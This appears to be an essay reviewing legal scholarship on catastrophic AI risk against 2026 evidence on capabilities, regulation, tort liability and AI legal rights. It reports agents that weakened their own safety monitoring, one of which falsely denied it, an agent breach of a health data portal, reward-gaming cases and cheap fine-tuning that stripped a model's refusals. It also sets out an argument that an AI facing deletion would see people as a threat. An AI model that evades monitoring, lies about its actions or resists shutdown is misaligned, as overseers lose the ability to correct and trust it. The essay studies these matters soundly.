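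METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured their progress on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also attempted. It rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

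These figures need some care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon might be anything from about 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would also shift the older horizons, so it doesn't undermine the finding of rapid growth.

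AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Klainerman cites a *Le Monde* headline in which someone complains that OpenAI has "annihilated my field of research".

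In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Experts had disagreed widely about when AI might solve one of these problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

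AI remains weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are little evidence for or against Calo's comparison of AI to a lower mammal, because a mouse finds food, avoids cats and raises its young, and none of these resembles a software task.

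Calo's claim that there was no visible path to general intelligence has turned out to be false. It is not yet known whether the current path will lead to a machine that rivals people in every domain.

### Reinforcement learning as the path

Haney called deep reinforcement learning the clearest path to AGI, and he was right that it would matter a great deal. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Its developers can then use reinforcement learning, giving it problems with checkable answers and adjusting its weights to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics.

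According to the same report, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. A computer can check a proof or run a program in moments, but nobody can quickly score the choice of a new research direction. This limit fits METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement.

The technique improved language models only after they had learned a great deal from human-written text. The evidence supports Haney's claim that the technique is important but refutes his claim that it does not need data.

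### The dates for AGI

Haney gave 2029 as the earliest estimate for AGI and about 2047 as the date most experts expected. Neither date has arrived. The later date was in line with a large 2023 survey, in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a similar survey a year earlier had produced a median of 2060. The estimate moved thirteen years in one year, so it is not a very stable guide. Researchers also gave substantially different answers when asked about "full automation" instead.

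METR's trend makes the earlier date more plausible than it seemed in 2018. If a horizon of 27 hours kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, in a little over six doublings, or about 22 months. By the autumn of 2028, AI could then complete software projects that take a person a year, with a 50% success rate. But the trend might slow, and such a system would not be AGI in Haney's sense unless it could also accomplish every other kind of goal, so it is too early to judge either date.

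Haney also predicted that AGI systems would rapidly become better than any human at improving their own software. When Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI could not yet improve itself recursively, with each version building a better one. Twenty of the researchers nevertheless named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

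A year later there was evidence of partial self-improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its main estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks full self-improvement could be less than a year away.

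Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Even a doubled pace at a company full of human researchers is far from a machine that far surpasses them. Haney's prediction about self-improvement is still undecided, though it has better support now than Good's argument gave it in 1965.

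### Machines that intend harm

Calo reported, without citing a source, that the mainstream AI community thought itself "hundreds of years away" from machines that could form an intent to harm. If that was true in 2017, opinion changed quickly, since the researchers chose 2047, only thirty years after his essay. They were asked about ability, not intent, but a machine that matched people at every task could presumably also plan to hurt someone.

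Calo's statement has been refuted as an account of what most researchers believe. It is still undecided whether any existing system can intend harm, partly because there is no agreed test for intention in a machine.

### Agents that got round their safeguards

McGinnis and Calo both doubted that a machine would have a motive of its own to resist people, and Calo thought somebody would have to program one into it.

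OpenAI's disclosures about its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now provide some evidence. The company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). METR investigated the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in another hacking incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

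Two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 are the most directly relevant to the dispute. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so.

OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were trying too hard to finish their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has a more worrying possible explanation. He argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (2026). A third possibility is that an agent was trying to escape oversight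 for some longer-term purpose. The two cases don't establish that, because a misread instruction could also have produced them. A misreading doesn't explain the false denial, but language models also say false things by mistake.

Over-persistence is a less reassuring explanation than it sounds, because an agent that removes a safeguard to finish a task, even a dull one, behaves much like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. A more informative test would be whether agents also weaken monitoring when doing so doesn't help with the task. If they did, over-persistence would be a poor explanation.

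These incidents refute the idea that a machine will get around human controls only if someone programs it to, though none was an attempt at domination. This weakens Calo's position more than McGinnis's, because McGinnis had accepted that an indifferent machine might solve problems in harmful ways. The narrower claim that a very capable machine would not try to take power is undecided.

### Warnings from inside the field

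Calo wrote that the warnings came "almost exclusively" from people with no work experience in AI. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence declaration that called the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks had earned them a share of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Bengio that year put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent.

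The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In September, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, drew over 110 million views (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Later that month, AI pioneers and executives warned that the "window for action may close" if AI began improving itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

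Experienced AI researchers still disagree about the threat. Yann LeCun, whom Calo quoted on testosterone, shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but argued the sceptical side against Russell. Field and colleagues found academics more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but they work among people who expect those systems to change the world.

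The warnings of famous researchers don't show what the rest of the field thinks. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority with high estimates pulled the mean well above the typical answer.

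The survey has two weaknesses. Only around one in seven of the about 20,000 researchers invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already feared an existential risk.

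UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries a more open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Extinction was not their main concern. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher may think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still worry more about something that seems almost certain, such as misinformation. Five per cent is very large for a risk of this kind, and Calo's own argument about low probability and high loss would justify paying attention to a far smaller one.

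Opinion may have moved again since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in November in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy, not an estimate of how likely extinction is.

One comparison slightly favours Calo. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers of 2023 and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. Outsiders who choose to attend such an event are evidently more frightened than most people in the field, though the audience answered more than two years later and its question contained an extra phrase about AI developing "unimpeded". Even so, Calo's claim about who gives the warnings is refuted.

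### Who can build the most capable systems

Scherer expected officials to have trouble finding AI research, but he also thought governments and large corporations might dominate it if computing power proved crucial.

Computing power did prove crucial. A securities filing in November 2026 showed that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Some of that will pay for serving customers rather than training new models, but no small research group could commit anything close to that much. Even a large country can have trouble keeping up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing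 capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

The identity of the leading companies has changed more than their number. In 2017 Calo listed seven: Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Baidu. Only Google and Facebook, now Meta, are among the six that signed the White House accord in 2026. Calo mentioned OpenAI in a footnote, as a well-funded non-profit trying to spread AI more widely. The evidence supports Scherer's prediction about large firms, but also shows that a newcomer with enough money can join them.

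Scherer was wrong that officials would struggle to find the leading developers, at least for the most powerful systems, because a data centre that fills several buildings and uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But the evidence supports his wider worry that officials would not know what those developers were doing. OpenAI's mathematics results came from a model that it had not released, and Australia's government learned in September of a breach that had happened in June.

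Haney thought that one person with a personal computer might build AGI, much as McGinnis had imagined researchers in garages. Nobody has trained one of the most capable models that way. Haney's claim is still undecided because a lone researcher could discover a much cheaper method, which is the possibility he had in mind when he mentioned Einstein. But nothing since 2018 supports the claim, and the rising cost of the leading systems counts against it.

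One person can, however, obtain a powerful system that somebody else has built. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the leading American ones by some months. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that large American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese open-weight models. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of using AI to reach a given score on a test falls about thirteenfold a year. If that continues, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost less than $5 in three years. A government that had regulated every large developer would still have to decide what to do about everyone who had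 downloaded a model.

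## How would scholars who take catastrophe seriously regulate AI and assign liability?

Once other people can download and alter a model, its developer can no longer rely on the safeguards it gave the model. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) opens with a study by researchers at MIT that shows how cheaply those safeguards can be removed. Participants told a language model, which Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million, that they wanted live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused to help. The researchers then spent about $200 on fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, who teach law at Alabama, Utah and UC Davis, concede that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making such a weapon, but they worry about how easily outsiders undid a leading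 company's controls.

Some scholars who take catastrophe seriously want developers to get permission before building a new system. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, asks regulators to prepare for disasters that nobody can predict. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would have courts charge a company that causes a smaller accident for the risk of a catastrophe as well.

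### Why regulate the technology as well as its uses?

Arbel and colleagues complain that legal scholarship had "offered little" to the debate over regulating AI, leaving it to companies and computer scientists. They praise earlier work on particular uses, such as who should pay when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but say hardly anyone had asked whether the law should regulate AI as a technology. They name Kolt as one of two notable exceptions. The complaint is a little unfair, since their footnote on the best earlier work includes Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) and omits Scherer, whose certification scheme covered AI systems of every kind and who also wrote about misaligned goals.

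The risks they describe range from biased hiring to human extinction. Amazon's hiring algorithm marked down women because it had learned from a history in which the company mostly hired men. Target's software inferred from a Minnesota teenager's purchases that she was pregnant, and the company sent her coupons for baby clothes before her father knew. Privacy law usually asks customers to consent to the use of their data, which protects them little when neither they nor the company can predict what a program will infer. Looking further ahead, the three expect risks from mass unemployment, autonomous weapons, dictators with much better surveillance, and so much convincing fake speech that voters stop believing anything.

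Arbel and colleagues then turn to misalignment, using examples from real programs. Researchers told a program called GenProg to repair software so that its output matched a test file, and it deleted the file. Another program, rewarded for surviving as long as possible at Tetris, paused the game forever. Arbel and colleagues compare the difficulty of instructing an AI system to that of writing a contract. A homeowner who tells a painter to "paint the house white" also means that the painter should leave the windows and the cat alone, but no contract can list everything. Painters share most of the homeowner's assumptions, and a court can fill the gaps afterwards, whereas an AI system may share none of those assumptions and the harm may be done before a case reaches court.

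Arbel and colleagues do not think a large AI calamity is likely, and they think an existential one is even less likely. They admitted that the models of the time had shown little sign of seeking power, but they found the evidence of deception fairly strong. In 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring, which strengthens this part of their case.

Arbel and colleagues use "systemic" regulation to mean rules that cover research, training and design as well as use. A representative of IBM had urged Congress to regulate only applications, such as AI that screens job applicants. Arbel and colleagues call this approach "myopic". A general-purpose model has too many uses for a legislature to write a law for each, and laws about known uses will miss harms that nobody has thought of yet. The model's developer also can't ensure that buyers will use it as intended. Some dangers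 come from the ability itself. A system that can infer private facts from shopping records threatens privacy in a bank as much as in a shop.

The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, as the MIT experiment shows. A rule about pharmaceutical research would not have applied to Meta's chatbot, and once someone had misused the altered version, it would have been too late for regulators to prevent the harm. The argument is weaker for bias in hiring, because an agency that examined the underlying model would not see the employer's choice of data or its use of the results, both of which matter a great deal.

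### Permission before training

Arbel and colleagues set out seven principles for American regulation. The most demanding is that government should approve AI systems in advance. They suggest a licensing regime in which a firm might need permission before developing a new system or applying an existing one in a new setting. The firm would have to justify the system on grounds such as safety, accuracy and non-discrimination. Unlike Scherer's voluntary certificate, the licence would be compulsory.

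Regulators would look at a system's design and objectives, its training runs, its tests and its release, because a mistake at any stage might be impossible to correct later. At OpenAI, a code change once reversed the sign of the reward during training, so a model learned to produce the text that people had rated worst. The reviewers had given very low ratings to sexually explicit writing, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Nobody was hurt, but Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an event as a major accident. The same mistake with a far more capable model might do damage before anyone noticed.

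These scholars would consider prohibiting some kinds of AI, including systems that repeatedly improve themselves, rewrite their own code, are highly autonomous or are connected to a wide range of physical tools. In 2024 only crude versions of these systems existed. Companies now sell agents that work for many hours without supervision, so a ban on "highly autonomous" AI would cover some of the industry's main products. The scholars would also restrict the publication of powerful models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

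The remaining principles are easier to accept. Government should pay for alignment research and might require AI companies to invest in it too. It should use several kinds of rule, in case one fails, and let the states experiment. American law should fit with international efforts without waiting for them. The three scholars would begin international work with public registers and shared technical standards, then move towards treaties, perhaps with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They answer Haney's fear of losing a race by pointing out that China and the European Union had so far regulated AI more actively than the United States. They add that a misaligned system endangers every country, including the one that builds it. That reply works if the main danger is loss of control, but a government that expects to control its AI and fears only that a rival will have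 a better one has much less reason to accept it.

Lawsuits would support the agency. An injured person can sue without waiting for officials to act, and the case may expose a dangerous design early. Many of the scholars whom Arbel and colleagues cite favour strict liability, because developers can anticipate the risks better than victims can and carelessness would be hard to prove. But Arbel and colleagues also want courts to be "extremely cautious" about publishing details of a model's architecture, training methods and even some outputs, which could help others build dangerous systems. They suggest that judges examine some material in private, though this secrecy would limit how well a case could warn the public, including other companies' customers.

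The main objection to the licensing plan is that its terms are vague and it could be very expensive. The article quotes a federal definition of AI that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which includes spam filters. If every new use needed a licence, a dental practice might have to apply before using a program to predict which patients would miss their appointments. Large companies could afford the lawyers, but small ones might give up, and the agency would spend its time on low-risk uses.

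Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation need not mean a ban and that licences could allow valuable, low-risk uses. They also say they are offering principles, not draft legislation. This is fair, but most of the difficulty lies in deciding which AI to regulate. New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold by the computing power used in training, which a company can measure. A rule like that would exempt the dentist, but it could also miss a $200 alteration to somebody else's model, the danger the article opens with.

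### Why the law neglects rare disasters

Kolt, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto, asks why lawmakers need prompting. He borrows the term "black swan" from the essayist Nassim Taleb for an event that nobody expects, has extreme effects and is easy to explain afterwards. His examples are the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though he notes that Taleb objected to calling the pandemic a black swan. The term also fits AI poorly, since hundreds of researchers have publicly warned of a catastrophe. But Kolt's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can say which disaster will happen, when, or how likely it is.

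Ordinary policy analysis handles such events badly because it encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to measure. Kolt cites Posner's *Catastrophe* on the law's neglect of these risks, and the legal scholar Michael Livermore on the reasons for it. Catastrophic risks often fall between agencies' responsibilities, so no official has the job of preventing them. Politicians who face regular elections gain little from reducing a danger that may be decades away. Voters and officials also find it hard to reason about low probabilities.

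Kolt thinks companies won't fill the gap, because they compete to release the most capable system and do not pay for harm that spreads across society. He reports an estimate that only about 2 per cent of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety. He is also sceptical of mild remedies. From 2020, the NeurIPS conference required authors to describe the wider effects of their research. Toby Shevlane, who interviewed leading researchers for an Oxford dissertation, concluded that this kind of review changed what people wrote in their papers but did not filter out the harmful ones. The same could happen under the state laws that now require AI companies to publish safety frameworks, although those companies face penalties that researchers submitting to the conference did not.

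Some features of AI also make surprises more likely. Kolt describes a model that failed completely at certain mathematical questions but answered them almost perfectly after longer training. Developers find only the abilities they test for, so a released model may have others, including dangerous ones. More capable models aren't reliably safer, either. In one study, more powerful language models answered some questions less truthfully than weaker ones did. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that other researchers have asked whether the sudden jumps in ability are real. If progress is smoother than it looks, regulators could foresee more than he supposes.

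He found three gaps in the rules that American and European lawmakers were considering. The rules did too little about general-purpose systems, whose faults can spread to every product that uses them. They also did little about criminals who adapt the technology, or about damage to institutions, such as worsening political polarisation. The EU has since narrowed the first gap. Arbel and colleagues report that the political agreement on its AI Act added duties to assess and reduce risk for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk.

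### Five principles for preparedness

Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", a set of five principles that draws on public health, financial regulation and climate policy. Anticipation makes preventing large-scale harm an explicit aim of AI regulation. Diversification means using several strategies that are unlikely to fail together. Scalability requires strategies that can expand along with the technology, and experimentation requires regulators to keep testing new ones. The last principle, recalibrating risk, means that officials should give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare a rule's costs and benefits.

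Diversification is the most useful of the five because a second safeguard adds little unless it works differently from the first. Suppose an agency's safety test misses one dangerous system in ten, and an outside auditor also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous system in a hundred gets past both, but if the auditor repeats the agency's test, both make the same mistakes and one in ten still gets through.

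Kolt's principles leave so much open that one agency could follow them and delay a new model for a month, while another could follow them and ban it. Kolt admits the uncertainty and presents his article as a roadmap, much as Calo had done seven years earlier. But the two articles reach different conclusions, and Kolt lists Calo among the legal scholars who play down the scale of the danger.

### Deciding without probabilities

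The hardest question for both articles is how a government can justify an expensive rule when nobody knows the probability of the disaster. Arbel and colleagues answer with a "maximin" strategy, taken mainly from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The decision-maker chooses the policy whose worst plausible result is least bad.

Suppose a government must decide whether to license advanced AI, and it scores the possible results in arbitrary units of welfare.

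| Policy | If AI proves safe | If AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 100 | −1,000 |
| Licensing | 80 | −100 |

The worst result is −1,000 without licensing and −100 with it, so a government using maximin would choose licensing whatever the chance that AI proves dangerous. A government that compared average results would choose licensing only if that chance were above about 2.2 per cent, where the two policies have the same average.

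Maximin can be applied without knowing the probability of catastrophe, but for the same reason it would require giving up the 20 units even if that probability were one in a billion. Sunstein therefore reserves it for potential catastrophes to which people cannot assign probabilities, and Arbel and colleagues speak of a "non-trivial" risk. But calling a risk non-trivial already involves roughly judging its probability. For AI, that judgement has some support, because the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent, which is above the threshold in the example. However, both the survey and the invented scores are too unreliable to settle the question.

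Critics can also object that slowing AI could leave people more exposed to other catastrophes. McGinnis had argued that advanced AI might warn people of disasters from other technologies, and a slower AI industry could leave them without that warning of a pandemic, for example. Arbel and colleagues reply that government could relax the rules in an emergency. They acknowledge that it might then be too late to develop the necessary system, but answer that a marginal gain in readiness for one uncertain disaster can't justify leaving another entirely unregulated. They also argue that later generations can always speed up AI development, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. This last argument is their best, though it supports caution with the most dangerous systems much more clearly than it supports requiring a licence for every new use.

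Kolt's answer is more practical. He points out that engineers who analyse hazards in complex systems already look for failures that are hard to anticipate. Health officials do not know which virus will cause the next pandemic, but they can still store protective equipment and watch for unusual illnesses. The comparison justifies measures that are cheap or useful in many emergencies, such as reporting accidents and keeping experts on the government's staff, but it doesn't settle whether an official should stop a profitable model that has so far harmed nobody.

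### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil, who teaches at Touro Law Center, would leave more of that decision to the companies and make them pay for the risks they take. He works mainly on climate change law, according to AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), and his reasoning resembles the economists' case for taxing carbon. A company that has to pay for the harm it imposes on others has a financial reason to find the cheapest way of reducing it.

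*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two faults in current American law. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, only in limited circumstances. Negligence is a poor test for a technology that nobody knows how to make safe. A developer might take every precaution that experts recommend and still release something very dangerous, and a victim who could not point to a better precaution would lose the case.

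Weil would therefore apply strict liability, which the law already uses for "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he gives the example of someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite. The neighbour must pay because blasting is uncommon and remains risky even when people do it carefully. Weil views developing the most advanced AI in much the same way.

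Even under strict liability, nobody could collect full damages after a catastrophe, which is the problem that defeated Scherer's Act. Weil would "pull forward" the expected cost of the catastrophe into cases where the victim can still collect. When an AI system causes a modest harm and the same conduct risked an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's computers and causes $1 million of damage. The evidence shows that releasing the agent also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is

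$1,000,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $100,000,000.

The company would pay $1 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages, even if the disaster never happened.

Weil adds that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to reduce the smaller harm further would also have reduced the larger risk. If the hospital's computers failed because of an ordinary bug, and fixing it would not have changed the chance of a disaster, the hospital should get only its $1 million. He expresses this as an elasticity, which measures how closely the catastrophic risk moves with the smaller harm. If a precaution that cuts accidents like the hospital's by 10 per cent also cuts the risk of disaster by 5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. A court that simply multiplied the punitive damages by the elasticity would reduce them to $50 million.

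The award also has to reflect how often such accidents happen. In the hospital example, a $100 million award charges the company for the whole risk only if each release of this kind causes one such accident on average. If only one release in ten causes an accident that leads to a lawsuit, the company pays an average of $10 million per release, so the award would have to be $1 billion to cover the whole risk. If each release causes ten accidents, $10 million per accident is enough.

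A small company could not pay an award of this size, so Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with higher cover for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer that might have to pay $100 million would want to inspect the model first and could refuse to cover it. Insurance would work somewhat like a licence, except that a private firm with its own money at stake would make the decision.

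### Would the damages work, and would courts award them?

One objection is that a developer might train its agents to avoid the small, visible mistakes that lead to lawsuits but leave in place a flaw that could one day cause a catastrophe. The public would then also lose the warning those mistakes provide. In an exchange about his summary, Weil accepts that this could happen and says it is why the formula gives the elasticity heavy weight. His reply is sound in principle, because a company would gain most by preventing the accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. But a court would have to know how the small failure and the large one are connected, which even the developers may not understand. And if no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe, no court can make the developer pay for the risk beforehand.

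Courts would also have to estimate the probability of disaster. If the chance in the hospital case were 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $1 million. Each side would hire experts, and Scherer had already doubted that juries could tell which expert represented mainstream science. An agency also has to judge how dangerous a model is, but it can set one standard for everyone, while two juries might reach estimates a hundred times apart for the same model.

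The most serious obstacle is the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few punitive awards much more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and in the hospital case the punitive award is a hundred times the compensation.

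Weil's supporters could point to *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000. The leading opinion considered the much greater harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had been referring to potential harm to the plaintiff, and it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster would be outside the hospital's case. Under these decisions, a court would probably strike down the $100 million award.

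A legislature might avoid the problem by creating a separate charge for dangerous AI, payable to the government, that would compensate for risk instead of punishing past conduct. This would be more like a tax than a tort and would need the kind of political support that Scherer's Act never had. Weil writes that his recommendations are "much more controversial" than his account of existing law, and that most objections come from people who doubt either the risk of catastrophe or the politics. The constitutional objection depends on neither doubt, so it should concern even readers who share his fears.

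Scholars who favour regulation tend to give lawsuits a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answered that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI", because it makes developers bear the risks they create. Arbel and colleagues are closer to the gap-filling view, since they expect that courts will be overworked, harms will be untraceable and penalties will be too small to deter. Liability doesn't require officials to understand the technology better than its makers do, but only a regulator can stop a system before it hurts anyone.

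### The proposals since 2024

Weil has kept to his plan. Harvard Law School's notice for his February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists strict liability, insurance that grows with a model's abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. It still describes liability as the central pillar of AI governance. Other legal scholars, including Dickinson, have moved the opposite way. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) takes a self-described "contrarian stance" against calls to prepare the law for emerging technologies.

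Kolt has revised his approach more than either of the others. His 2024 article was about what regulators should do, while *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) examines what happens when AI systems themselves sign contracts, bring lawsuits and help write the law. Kolt cites the 2024 article and that of Arbel and colleagues as reasons to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, though he accepts that there are strong grounds to doubt whether anyone can or should build it.

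He imagines a company whose only human member is its founder. One AI agent gathers market data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors, all without supervision. The agents may break a website's terms, copy a protected invention or mislead the investors. The law does not treat the agents as persons, so nobody can sue them, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for acts he neither ordered nor knew about. All three 2024 proposals assume that a court or an agency can find a human or a company to hold responsible for what an AI system does.

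Kolt favors "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to obey the law and respect the values behind it. This would cover conduct that no regulator sees, and it gives engineers a more definite target than human values in general. But he acknowledges that existing law was written for people, and that very capable agents might influence the rules they are supposed to follow. Legal alignment also depends on solving part of the alignment problem, since a developer that cannot make a system pursue the right goals may not be able to make it obey the law either. Salib and Goldstein start from that possibility and propose giving AI systems some legal rights.

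## Could legal rights for AI systems make humans safer?

Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, would give AGI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They propose these rights to protect humans, whether or not an AI can suffer. They think laws aimed at the people who build and use AI will fail once AI systems can act without human oversight.

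### Why they expect conflict

Companies are racing to build AGI, and Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to be misaligned because nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal. A system can learn the wrong goal in training even when the reward is right. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect apples in a simulated world full of monsters, where it could also pick up shields to protect itself. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

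The two authors focus on misaligned systems that can reason strategically and have what they call moderate power. People can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one could defeat humanity with little risk to itself. A system in between could do enormous damage but might lose an all-out conflict.

American law treats AI as property, so the owner may copy, restrict, alter or delete it. A company has good reason to use these powers, because a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system can't pursue its own goals in its spare time or pay for its own upkeep, because the company owns all its time and earnings. If the system resisted deletion, the government would probably side with the company, so the system would have reason to treat people in general as a threat. Shutting it down benefits the company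 but exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter a system that already expects deletion, because it has nothing more to lose.

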